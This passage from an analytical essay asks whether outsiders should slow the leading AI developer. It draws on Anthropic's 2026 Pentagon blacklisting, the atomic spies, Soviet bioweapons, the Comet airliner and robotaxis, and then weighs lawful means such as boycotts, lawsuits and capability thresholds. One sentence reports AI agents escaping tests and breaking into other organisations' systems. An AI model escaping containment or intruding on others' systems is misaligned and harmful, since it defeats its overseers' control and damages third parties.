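In August, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for being a critic. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that she cited the Pentagon's continued efforts to work with Anthropic as evidence that it didn't really fear sabotage. A majority of the D.C. Circuit panel saw "ample support" for the supply chain risk label, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit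 Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Anthropic's rivals took on Pentagon work without waiting for the courts to rule. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day Anthropic lost its contract. In May the department cleared eight companies for its classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which owns xAI (Breaking Defense, 2026). By mid-June it had moved at least two thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models (Fortune, 2026). On 10 September its technology chief, Emil Michael, said that about 90% of classified systems had been moved, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Michael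 added that military users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than either, but he had every reason to say that the switch had gone well.

This took about six and a half months for a customer that had relied on one supplier. Anthropic made it easier by offering to help with the handover. Customers with less at stake could presumably switch faster.

### Did OpenAI keep Anthropic's limits?

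OpenAI took the work, but in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) it opposes Anthropic's designation and says it asked the Pentagon to offer every developer the same terms. It claims the same two limits as Anthropic and adds a third, on high-stakes automated decisions.

But the contract allows "all lawful purposes", the phrase Anthropic had rejected. It bars using the models to direct autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy already requires human control. For the rest, OpenAI relies on practical safeguards. It runs the models on its own cloud, keeps its own safety systems and has security-cleared staff involved. These safeguards might restrain the Pentagon better than a contractual promise, since OpenAI could see some violations. They might matter less if the law changed, though OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws as they stand today.

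Customers sided with Anthropic. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reports that Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States the day after the blacklisting, and that some social media users called for a boycott of ChatGPT. On 2 March, OpenAI and the Pentagon added to their agreement an explicit ban on the deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. OpenAI says this clarified its existing principles. The timing suggests that the public reaction helped bring about the change. If so, Anthropic moved its rival's terms closer to its own by losing a contract, and didn't need a technical lead to do it.

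Even so, the Pentagon ended up with suppliers that accepted a phrase its first supplier had refused. If an outsider removes a developer because of its limits, the customer will probably find another with different limits.

### What the designation cost Anthropic

Anthropic warned that US government retaliation could cost it billions (MLex, *Anthropic could lose billions from US government retaliation, company says*). In April, the D.C. Circuit agreed that the company was likely to "suffer some irreparable harm" (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026). Anthropic lost defence contractors as partners.

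The company still grew extremely fast. Fortune (2026) reported that more than a million people a day signed up for Claude in the first week of March. Annualised revenue, which projects the current rate over a full year, was roughly $14 billion in February, according to the aggregator Particle News. By 31 October it had grown nearly sixfold to about $81 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, up 45% from the previous quarter, according to Wheatley's *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B* (2026), which implies second-quarter revenue of about $11.6 billion.

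The Pentagon contract had a ceiling of $200 million, about 1.4% of a year's revenue at February's rate. Even a loss of $5 billion a year, which is in the range the company feared, would be only about 6% of revenue at October's rate. Particle News also reports that demand had strained Anthropic's supply of computing power so badly that it rented a large data centre tied to Musk's companies. A developer in that position can give a lost customer's chips to other customers, so the loss hardly slows it. One of the companies that took over Anthropic's military work was also connected to the data centre's owner.

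Anthropic's models also moved up in the rankings. The company disclosed Claude Mythos the day before the D.C. Circuit refused to pause the designation, and by June it had a clear lead on Artificial Analysis's public ranking. Anthropic was one of the leading developers when the government began attacking it, and nine months later it ranked first on the measures outsiders can see.

Still, Anthropic might have grown even faster without the attack. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, in the filing for its planned share sale, the company warns that the dispute could seriously harm its reputation however the courts rule, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. Companies tend to list every conceivable risk in such filings. But customers who choose another supplier don't show up in any figure, and the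 surge of sympathy that brought Anthropic new users may not last as long as the label.

### Four episodes and no control group

The first episode contains two separate blows, the founding of OpenAI and the founding of Anthropic, so the table has five rows.

| Blow | Leader | Position about a year later | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding of OpenAI, 2015 | Google | first | OpenAI |
| Founding of Anthropic, 2021 | OpenAI | first or close to it | Anthropic |
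| ChatGPT, 2022 | Google | behind OpenAI | OpenAI and Microsoft |
| Removal of Altman, 2023 | OpenAI | first or close to it | Anthropic and several new companies |
| Blacklisting, 2026 | Anthropic, in military AI | first on public rankings after nine months | OpenAI, xAI and other suppliers |

A competitor overtook the leader only once, when it released a product that people wanted. In the other cases, the leader lost some researchers, a chief executive or a customer, but kept most of its staff and its computing power. Whatever it lost went to someone else. This suggests that an outsider is unlikely to gain much time by weakening a leader.

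How much caution each company kept may have depended on how much it stood to lose. Google relaxed its reviews when it thought its main business was in danger. Anthropic kept its two limits when they cost it a small share of its revenue and won it many admirers. If so, a mild attack may leave a careful leader just as careful, but one severe enough to slow it might also change its standards. The two companies differ in so many other ways, though, that this is little more than a guess.

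No one can observe what would have happened if Google had stayed ahead in 2022 or Anthropic had kept its Pentagon contract. AI was also improving quickly and attracting a lot of investment throughout, so a leader could suffer real damage and still look stronger a year later. The four episodes didn't all end with looser safety practice, and even if they had, it could have been chance, since four coin tosses all come up heads one time in 16.

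The four cases also aren't independent, because the same few people keep appearing in them. Amodei was at Google when he worked on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, helped build GPT-3 at OpenAI, founded Anthropic, declined to replace Altman as OpenAI's CEO, and then refused the Pentagon's terms. Altman and Musk appear nearly as often, and a different group of people might have produced a different history.

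None of the attackers was a safety-minded outsider trying to slow the leader. OpenAI's founders wanted a competitor, its board wanted an honest chief executive, and the Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions. A campaign that openly aimed to slow the leader would try to keep staff and customers from moving to a rival, which nobody in these episodes did. The public would also react differently to such a campaign, since Anthropic won sympathy partly because the government seemed to be punishing it for its principles.

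The choice of cases probably makes attacks look more futile than they are, because people remember the companies that survived. A developer that lost its best researchers or its funding early enough would never have become a leader, so nobody would now list it as one that outsiders had stopped.

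## What do earlier races in dangerous technologies show?

The lead in AI has changed hands only a few times, and among much the same people. Older technology races are over, or much further along, and historians have since learned much that the participants hid. In one of those races, an insider tried to shrink the leader's lead because he thought the lead itself was dangerous. AI's short history has no such case.

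### The physicist who feared a monopoly

In 1944, Theodore Hall was a 19-year-old physicist at Los Alamos, the laboratory where the United States was secretly developing the first atomic bombs. He approached a Soviet representative in New York and offered to spy. *Nuclear espionage and AI governance* quotes his reasons from notes that a former KGB agent made in the agency's archives. Hall called the Soviet Union "the only country that could be trusted with such a terrible thing". Since nobody could take the bomb away from other countries, he thought the Soviets should keep up with its development so that nobody could blackmail them at the peace conference.

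More than 50 years later, he said he had worried about an American monopoly if a depression followed the war, and had meant only to tell the Soviets that the project existed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Spy Suspect Says He Feared Nuke 'Monopoly' in 1944*. But the KGB notes record that he wanted the Soviets to follow the project's experiments and construction, so he probably intended more than he later admitted.

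Klaus Fuchs, a German-born Communist on the British team at Los Alamos, also gave the Soviets a great deal of information. He stopped meeting his courier in early 1949, and in his confession he said he had come to reject some of the beliefs that had led him to spy. After his release from prison, he told KGB agents more or less the opposite. Whichever account was true, he couldn't take the information back.

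Hall and Fuchs shortened the American lead by helping a rival, but they did not delay the American bomb. Hall's motive still resembled the fear, described earlier, that a developer far ahead of everyone else could use its lead to dominate them.

### How much time did the spies save?

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb, a copy of an American design, on 29 August 1949, four years after the first American test. In November 1950, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission said that Fuchs had saved the Soviets between one and two years, according to the newspaper report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. In April 1951, *Soviet Atomic Espionage*, a report by the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, put the saving from Fuchs and three others together at 18 months or more. The three did not include Hall, whom American intelligence had identified from decrypted Soviet cables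 but let go to avoid revealing that it could read them.

The historian David Holloway thinks the Soviets could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spying, which implies that spying saved them two to three years. Another historian, Michael Gordin, isn't sure it saved them any time, because they checked the stolen information so laboriously. He concedes that they "surely saved much uncertainty". *Nuclear espionage and AI governance*, which quotes both, argues in response to Gordin that checking a design is usually easier than inventing one. That seems right, and a saving of around two years is plausible, but nobody has calculated it in any detail.

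Uranium supply, as well as spying, affected the Soviet schedule. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway explains that in August 1945 the Soviets didn't know where they would get their uranium. They had found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, and the project's scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, estimated that this saved a year in building their first experimental reactor. This lucky find may therefore have saved about half as much time as the spying.

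The leader's success probably mattered more than either. A British report showing that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow through a spy in October 1941, and nobody acted on it. By Holloway's estimate, the Soviet project employed about 1,000 people or fewer in early 1945. Two weeks after the United States destroyed Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb his highest priority, and by 1951 the project employed more than 600,000. The United States had also published an official account of its project, which the Soviets used as a general guide. So even a follower with excellent spies needed to see the leader succeed before it committed itself fully to the race. If that holds for AI, an impressive demonstration by the leader could speed up its rivals more than the theft of its methods would.

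American officials badly overestimated how long their nuclear monopoly would last. Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* collects their forecasts. Leslie Groves, the general who ran the bomb project, told the Senate in November 1945 that the Soviets would probably need 15 to 20 years to build a bomb if they worked in complete secrecy. In September 1948, less than a year before the Soviet test, the CIA thought the most likely date was mid-1953. The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz came closer in 1946, when they estimated five years.

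Gordin points out that none of the forecasts explicitly allowed for spies. Bethe and Seitz's estimate implies a date of about 1951, which is when Holloway thinks the Soviets could have built a bomb without spies, so leaving them out may have been the two physicists' only error. Groves had more secret information than anyone and made a much larger error. He knew that his government controlled 97% of the world's known uranium, but he didn't expect uranium to be plentiful, or Stalin to sacrifice so much of a ruined economy to the project. An AI company could misjudge its lead in the same way, because it knows far more about its own difficulties than about its rival's determination.

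### Did a shorter monopoly make the world safer?

In a 1995 statement, Hall suggested that history, if left unchanged, might have led to atomic war, and gave the example of the United States bombing China in 1949 or the early 1950s. Nobody can rule this out, but the United States had a monopoly for four years after Japan's surrender and didn't use the bomb again, which is some evidence against him.

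*Nuclear espionage and AI governance* makes the opposite case. In 1948 Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South because he feared the United States would intervene. In 1950 he agreed, partly because he believed his bomb would deter the Americans. If the spies helped Stalin get the bomb sooner, or just made him more certain of getting it, they may have helped start a war that killed millions of people.

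The right judgement depends largely on what Stalin would have done in 1950 without a bomb. If he would have again refused to support the North Korean invasion, the spies made a war more likely. If he would have supported it anyway, the United States would have fought North Korea and then China while it was the only country with atomic weapons, and Hall's fear looks much more reasonable.

The discovery of the spies also did damage. In 1946 the exposure of Allan Nunn May, a British physicist who had spied for the Soviets, may have made it harder to place atomic weapons under international control. On 31 January 1950, four days after Fuchs signed his confession, President Truman ordered work on the far more powerful hydrogen bomb to continue. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) links the confession to a second order that Truman gave soon afterwards. Truman had other reasons, above all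 the Soviet test. But spying tends to shorten the leader's lead and increase enmity, and each of these raises the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

Hall also had no good way to judge the country he was helping. He trusted the Soviet Union because of its ideology, shortly before Stalin's secret police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, took charge of its bomb project. Hall's fear of a monopoly was reasonable, but he couldn't judge from that alone whether the runner-up deserved his help.

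### A renunciation that Moscow didn't trust

Biological weapons are a rare case of a leading power giving up a weapon unilaterally. On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would end its offensive programme, which had just reached fruition after 25 years, according to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology. The United States then destroyed its stocks and converted its facilities.

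The Soviet Union, by contrast, approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, according to Leitenberg's 2014 testimony to the US Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. It signed a convention banning such weapons in April 1972 and violated it from the day it came into force in March 1975. Britain's draft of the convention had provided for inspections, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed that provision. The Soviet programme grew to between 40 and 50 facilities, and Western governments learned how large it was only after one of its directors defected in 1989.

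An earlier clue came in April 1979, when people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk began to fall ill with anthrax. At least 66 died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American agencies suspected a leak from a military laboratory, but some scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, doubted this. Even a leak would not have proved a violation, according to declassified documents at the National Security Archive, because it could have come from defensive research, which the Biological Weapons Convention allowed.

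Meselson later led the team that settled the matter. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone running south from the laboratory, and livestock had died further along the same line. The line matched the wind direction just before the outbreak. By then President Yeltsin had admitted that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme. The admission took 13 years, even though dozens of people had died in a large city.

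### Did American restraint cause the Soviet expansion?

Most of the evidence suggests that the expansion had other causes and that American restraint failed to prevent it. But the restraint may also have made the expansion more attractive, because a weapon that no adversary had, or knew it had to defend against, offered Soviet generals an advantage they couldn't get from missiles.

*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) lists six factors behind the decision, and the American withdrawal isn't one of them. The Soviet programme had existed since 1928. The army habitually copied new American technology, and Soviet leaders expected to keep the work secret. An ambitious biochemist, Yuri Ovchinnikov, wanted money for Soviet genetics, which had fallen far behind the West. He supposedly said that the Communist Party's leaders wouldn't pay for ten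 new medicines but would fully support work on one weapon.

Supporters of the expansion also argued that the United States was still developing such weapons in secret. They could have argued this more easily if the United States had actually been doing so. Nixon's decision may even have helped their opponents in the Soviet defence ministry, who already thought biological weapons were pointless compared with nuclear ones.

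The United States weakened the effect of its own restraint. Even after November 1969, a double agent working for American agencies was telling the Soviets that a covert weapons programme continued. The deception ended in mid-1971, before the Soviet leadership decided to violate the convention. According to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote in their 2012 history that the deception might have led to the huge expansion of Soviet anthrax production. In 2014 Leitenberg told Congress that he thought it had not affected the decision to violate the convention. The Soviet documents he obtained never mention the deception, though they date only from 1986 onwards.

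Honest restraint would have been hard to prove too. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former American weapons laboratories that were becoming a cancer research centre, and complained that his visit was superficial. He could see that the army had left, but not whether the work had moved to a university or a company. An AI company that pauses one training run has a similar problem, because its rivals can't easily check what it is doing with its chips.

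The American decision to give up biological weapons is a poor guide to what an AI leader would lose by stopping, because the United States still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack and so lost fairly little. A leader's past work can also keep helping its rivals after the leader stops. Leitenberg observes that virtually every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed something already visible in the American programme before 1969, and that the Pentagon had carelessly published technical details.

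### What Boeing could learn from the Comet

The de Havilland Comet, built in Britain, became the first jet airliner in regular service on 2 May 1952. It was much faster than the propeller aircraft it competed with, and no other manufacturer had a jet airliner ready. On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline grounded its Comets, and engineers changed everything they thought might have caused the crash. Flights resumed on 23 March, although nobody knew the cause. Sixteen days later another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21 people.

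This time the British government withdrew the aircraft's certificate. The navy recovered much of the Elba wreck from the seabed. Investigators put the body of another Comet in a tank of water and imitated flights by repeatedly raising and lowering the pressure inside until the cabin split. A public inquiry under Lord Cohen concluded that metal fatigue had destroyed the Elba aircraft. That aircraft had made 1,290 pressurised flights, and the Naples aircraft about 900.

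De Havilland hadn't been careless by the standards of the time. It had put a section of cabin through more than 16,000 pressure cycles before the section failed. But engineers had first subjected that section to a much higher pressure, and the investigators concluded that this had strengthened the metal and made the later result misleading. A developer can therefore do more testing than its regulator requires and still be badly wrong about its product.

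A redesigned Comet began crossing the Atlantic in October 1958, three weeks before Boeing's 707. Boeing went on to sell more than 800 of its 707s to airlines, while de Havilland built 114 Comets of all types. The accidents had delayed de Havilland by more than four years, but they can't explain all of the gap in sales. The 707 was faster and could carry roughly twice as many passengers, and a large air force order for a related tanker helped Boeing pay for its factory, so de Havilland might have lost the market even without the crashes.

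The inquiry also came too late to influence most of Boeing's important decisions about the 707, because Boeing had unveiled the prototype in May 1954, five months before the inquiry opened. But the findings gave Boeing four years to check the cabin before the 707 carried any passengers. John Cunningham, de Havilland's chief test pilot, later said that American manufacturers had privately admitted that the same thing would have happened to them if it hadn't happened to the Comet first.

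If he was right, the follower was safer because the leader had gone first and failed. This somewhat supports letting a leader keep its place, since somebody has to discover the unexpected flaw. But the argument holds only if people survive the failure and can study it. The Comet's crashes killed the people on board, but investigators with no stake in the answer could still examine the wreckage and test other Comets.

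Suppose instead that the first use of a technology has a 20% chance of killing everyone. The follower couldn't learn from that disaster, though it would be the most informative outcome, because the follower would be dead too. In the other 80% of cases, the follower sees the leader take the risk and survive. That success should make everyone somewhat more confident, but it may also lead the follower to conclude that the precautions it was planning are unnecessary.

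AI has had accidents like the Comet's, such as when agents escaped from tests and broke into other organisations' systems. Other developers can learn from these if the company responsible publishes enough detail. But such accidents may not resemble the one that matters most, because a system too weak to resist its developers can't show how a stronger one would behave when it no longer has to obey them.

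### Did regulators remove the careless drivers?

Driverless cars come closest to a race in which authorities stopped dangerous competitors and left the leader in place. Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, had already put cars on Arizona's roads with nobody in the driver's seat by 18 March 2018. That day, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

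The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Uber's system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber hadn't designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while the computer was driving. The safety driver was looking at a phone. A few months earlier, Uber had cut the number of staff in each car from two to one.

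Uber was testing in Arizona partly because California had been stricter. In December 2016, California cancelled the registrations of 16 cars that Uber was testing without a permit, and Uber moved them to Arizona, where the governor welcomed them. After Herzberg's death, the governor suspended Uber's tests. The company resumed testing in Pittsburgh that December, then gave its driverless division to a start-up, Aurora, in 2020, along with $400 million in investment. By then the division was losing a great deal of money, so regulators were only partly responsible for Uber giving it up.

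Cruise, which General Motors controlled, was a more serious competitor. In August 2023 California allowed both Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October a human driver hit a woman there and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. The Cruise car stopped, then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

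California suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later. The state's motor vehicle department said that the cars weren't safe, that Cruise had misrepresented their safety, and that it had at first failed to disclose the dragging. Cruise disputed the accusation about disclosure, but a law firm it had hired later blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators. Cruise recalled 950 cars, its chief executive resigned, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis after spending more than $10 billion. A human driver had caused the original collision, so Cruise might well have survived if it had been open about what its own car did next.

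Waymo kept growing, from about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to more than half a million by November 2026, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). The article also reports Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, in which its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

This is a much better safety record than any AI company can offer, though it is stronger evidence about injuries than about deaths. American drivers are involved in roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so about three would be normal over that distance, and with numbers this small even a large difference could be luck. Waymo's survival also doesn't prove that it was always the careful company, since it might not have survived if one of its cars had been behind that hit-and-run driver in San Francisco.

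California has since acted against the leader as well. On 11 November 2026 it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt. The company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but continued to operate on city streets. Later that month it issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

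Regulators removed a rival that had misled them and restrained the leader without destroying it. Removing the rival fits the earlier finding that weakening a reckless follower helps whether only the winner's safety counts or everyone's does. The freeway ban weakened the leader over one dangerous activity, with little risk to its overall position. Regulators could be this precise because they knew which cars had driven badly, on which roads and on which day.

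### Where AI resembles these races

The four races differ from one another in ways that affect how much each can tell us about AI.

| Race | How long the truth took to emerge | How long the follower took to catch up | Who was in danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bombs | less than a month for the Soviet test, but years for the spies | 4 years | anyone, if war broke out |
| Biological weapons | 13 years after the Sverdlovsk leak | unclear, because the leader stopped | enemies and the developer's own citizens |
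| Jet airliners | about a year | 6 years | passengers and crew |
| Driverless cars | about 3 weeks for Cruise's crash | Waymo still leads in the United States | passengers and other road users |
| Frontier AI | about 7 months for one of Anthropic's incidents | usually a few months | possibly everyone |

Some AI incidents are easy to detect, particularly when a model attacks somebody else's computers. Others may leave no visible damage and no victim to report them. Anthropic found its January incident only by searching its own records, which an outsider couldn't have done. In this respect AI is closer to the Soviet laboratories than to airliners or cars, because much of the important work happens in private and looks similar whether its purpose is dangerous or benign. But AI companies give some outside evaluators access, whereas Soviet leaders denied for years that their weapons programme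 existed.

The atomic race resembles the AI race most in its politics. In both, governments fear a rival's monopoly, and each side's secrecy makes the other assume the worst. But somebody has to decide to drop a bomb, whereas an AI system might cause a catastrophe that nobody chose. AI developers therefore have a stronger common interest in restraint than the two superpowers had, if they believe in the danger. The Soviet biological weapons programme suggests that relying on this interest is risky, since its managers endangered their own citizens and carried on for more than a decade after the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk.

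Followers also catch up much faster in AI. The Soviets needed four years and an enormous national effort to match the American atomic bomb, and Boeing's jet airliner entered service six years after the Comet. De Havilland had no close rival, so grounding the Comet after its crashes took jet airliners out of service in the West for a while. If a regulator suspended Anthropic's models for even one year, OpenAI would probably overtake Anthropic within months.

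Regulators of aircraft and cars could wait for a crash before acting, because each crash harmed a limited number of people and left evidence to investigate. After the Elba crash, regulators allowed flights to resume before anyone knew the cause, and 21 more people died. The equivalent mistake with AI would be to treat a company's pause as sufficient because the company has changed everything it can think of, when nobody has explained why its model misbehaved.

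## Which means of slowing reach only the leader, and what else do they do?

Nobody can slow Anthropic as precisely as California could slow Waymo by barring it from freeways and leaving the rest of its business alone. Outsiders can take away some of Anthropic's staff, money, customers or chips, or ask a court or legislature to restrict it, but most of what it loses will be useful to somebody else.

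Theft, sabotage and violence are unacceptable because they are crimes that endanger people and would destroy the trust that any agreement to slow down depends on.

The table compares the lawful means. Its entries are rough judgements.

| Means | Does it slow the leader alone? | How soon do rivals gain? | Can it be reversed? | Effect on the leader's safety work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing to work there | yes, slightly | within weeks if staff join a rival | only partly | severe, because worried people leave first |
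| Refusing to invest | yes, slightly | when the money reaches a rival | yes | small, unless the company has to cut costs |
| Customer boycott | yes, after a delay | within days | yes | small at first |
| Lawsuit against one company | yes, if a court orders it | when the court acts | usually, on appeal | mixed, since it can expose records but discourage candour |
| Exclusion from government contracts | yes, slightly | within days | yes, but slowly | small, unless it punishes safety limits |
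| Limits on one company's chips | yes | within months | yes, after a delay | severe, because safety research needs chips |
| Rule above a capability threshold | only until others reach the threshold | while the leader waits | yes, by changing the rule | possibly good, because it gives researchers time |

### Staff, money and customers

People who worry about AI are the most likely to refuse to work for a leading developer, so their refusal hurts safety work most. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers making its models more capable and 100 working on safety. If 50 capability researchers and 40 safety researchers leave, the company loses about 5% of its capability research and 40% of its safety research.

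Where departing researchers go also matters. California doesn't enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so a researcher can leave Anthropic and start at OpenAI within weeks. A researcher who moves to a university or an outside evaluator slows the leader a little without helping the runner-up. A public resignation probably has more effect through politics than through lost labour. But a researcher can resign only once, and then loses access to the information that made the criticism worth hearing.

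Refusing to invest in Anthropic has less effect now that its shares trade publicly. An investor who sells shares sells them to another investor, and the company keeps the money it has already raised. A lower share price would make raising new money more expensive, but investors didn't seem to mind when Anthropic slowed itself down. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading on news of its training delay and 14-day wait (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*). That is only one morning's trading, but it doesn't suggest that a leader must race to keep its investors.

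A customer can switch from Claude to ChatGPT in an afternoon, so a boycott helps rivals almost immediately. It may also speed up the leader's research for a while. Suppose a developer uses half its chips to serve customers and half for research. If it loses a tenth of its customers, it can move 5% of all its chips to research, giving research 10% more computing power. The boycott slows research only later, when the company has less money for new chips.

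Customers have a better chance of getting a specific change that the company can easily make. Public anger, for example, probably helped tighten OpenAI's Pentagon contract within days. A government could use its purchases in the same way by buying only from developers that let in outside evaluators. Every supplier would then face the same condition, and none would lose business for being the leader.

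### A lawsuit against five developers

On 12 November 2026, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed suit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs want to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

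By suing all five, the nonprofits avoid giving first place to OpenAI or Google. In the earlier example, stopping only the leader gains three months, while stopping every American developer gains seven if the Chinese developer keeps to its schedule. But a lasting halt would put the Chinese developer first, and the suit can't prevent that.

The suit probably won't stop anyone soon. Under California's main unfair competition law, private plaintiffs must show that they have lost money or property, which is difficult when the harm they fear hasn't happened yet. A judge may also hesitate to halt an industry based on a forecast. The case could still be useful if it reaches discovery, when each side must hand over documents. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made public much that outsiders couldn't otherwise have learned, and records of who can stop a training run would be at least as valuable.

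But because plaintiffs can use executives' warnings against them, every company's lawyers now have a reason to discourage such statements. A chief executive who says that AI could kill everyone gives plaintiffs better evidence than one who says nothing, so lawsuits could hurt a developer that is frank about danger more than one that hides it.

Lawsuits for damages fall on whichever developer caused the harm, which may not be the leader. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei writes that obeying AI legislation shouldn't protect a company from being sued. Mowshowitz agrees, but thinks liability isn't enough on its own because it doesn't give companies the right incentives. One reason is that a company can't pay out more than it is worth, and after human extinction nobody would be left to sue it.

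### Chips and capability thresholds

AI chips are scarce, so if a supplier refuses to sell them to the leader, another developer will probably buy them. Limiting the leader's chips therefore slows the leader and speeds up its rivals. It also makes the leader's safety research harder, because researchers need chips to run the models they study, and the company's managers decide which projects lose chips.

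American export controls restrict countries rather than individual companies. They slow Chinese developers, which gives American ones more room to slow down. Amodei wants to keep the controls while American companies pace themselves, and Mowshowitz supports three bills for this purpose.

A rule that applies above a capability threshold affects the leader first. Whether the leader stays ahead depends on the rule's details. Suppose a regulator in the earlier example won't let either developer pass the dangerous level without permission.

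| Rule | Leader may continue | Runner-up may continue | Lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | month 12 | month 15 | 3 months |
| Three-month review for each | month 15 | month 18 | 3 months |
| Three-month review for the leader, one month for the runner-up | month 15 | month 16 | 1 month |
| Ceiling on everyone until month 18 | month 18 | month 18 | none |

The shorter review in the third case is quite likely, because a regulator learns what to look for during the first review. The ceiling gains the most time, but it leaves the developers tied when it ends, and a tie was the most dangerous position in Armstrong and colleagues' model. A regulator could avoid a tie by letting each developer continue when it meets a safety standard. That would also give the leader a reason to use the wait for safety research, a reason it wouldn't have if the ceiling ended on a fixed date.

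### The unilateralist's curse

A boycott needs thousands of people, but a senior researcher can take a whole team to the runner-up without asking anyone outside it. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg examine the danger of such decisions in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). They consider a group of well-meaning people who can each act alone and who each estimate the benefit of acting with some error. Whoever overestimates the benefit most is most likely to act, so the group acts more often than it should, even if nobody in it is reckless.

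Suppose weakening the leader would do harm, with a true value of −1, and the errors in people's estimates of that value follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One person has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking it worthwhile. If people judge independently, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 58% among five people and 85% among eleven. If the eleven acted only when most of them agreed, they would make the mistake about 0.4% of the time. They would also rarely fail to act when they should, because if the true value were +1, most of them would recognise it 99.6% of the time.

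Real groups would do worse than this. People concerned with AI safety read the same essays and often know each other, so eleven of them may provide only three or four independent judgements. A majority can also share a bias. For example, employees who own stock in the leader may be too reluctant to weaken it.

People can sometimes follow Bostrom and colleagues' principle of conformity without a vote. Someone who can't consult the others can ask why people with the same information haven't acted, and require a larger expected benefit before acting alone. In the example, each of the eleven would have to act only if they estimated the benefit to be at least about 1.2, instead of just above zero, for the group to make the mistake no more often than one person would.

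Theodore Hall, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. Many of his colleagues could have done the same, but very few thought it wise. Lawsuits carry less risk of one person acting on bad judgment, because a judge has to agree with whoever brings one.

The curse also applies to AI developers. Each can build a dangerous system without the others' consent, and the one that most underestimates the danger may build one first. A rule that applied to all developers would take that decision away from the most optimistic company.

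### Would a weaker leader make a pause easier to agree?

A leader that falls behind could become more willing to accept a common rule because it would have less to give up, but the runner-up could become less willing because its chance of winning would improve.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model this choice for two states. Each can race towards superintelligence or pause to make it as safe as possible. A state that pauses is less likely to win but still can. The chance of catastrophe is 15% if the winner raced and zero if it paused. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *W* to its rival, where *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 (none) to 1 (winner takes all). A catastrophe is worth −*C* to both states.

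If its rival pauses, a state does better by pausing too when *C* is at least

[*W* / (1 − *s*)] × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × *L* − 1.

If its rival races, the state pauses only when *C* is at least

[*sW* / (1 − *s*)] × (e^*B* − 1) × *L* − 1.

Here *s* = 0.85 is the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe, and *L* is the state's chance of losing when both make the same choice. The boost from racing is *B* = (1 − *s*) / σ, where σ measures uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence.

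The table uses these formulas with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.2. When both states make the same choice, the leader has an 88% chance of winning with the large gap and a 73% chance with the small one.

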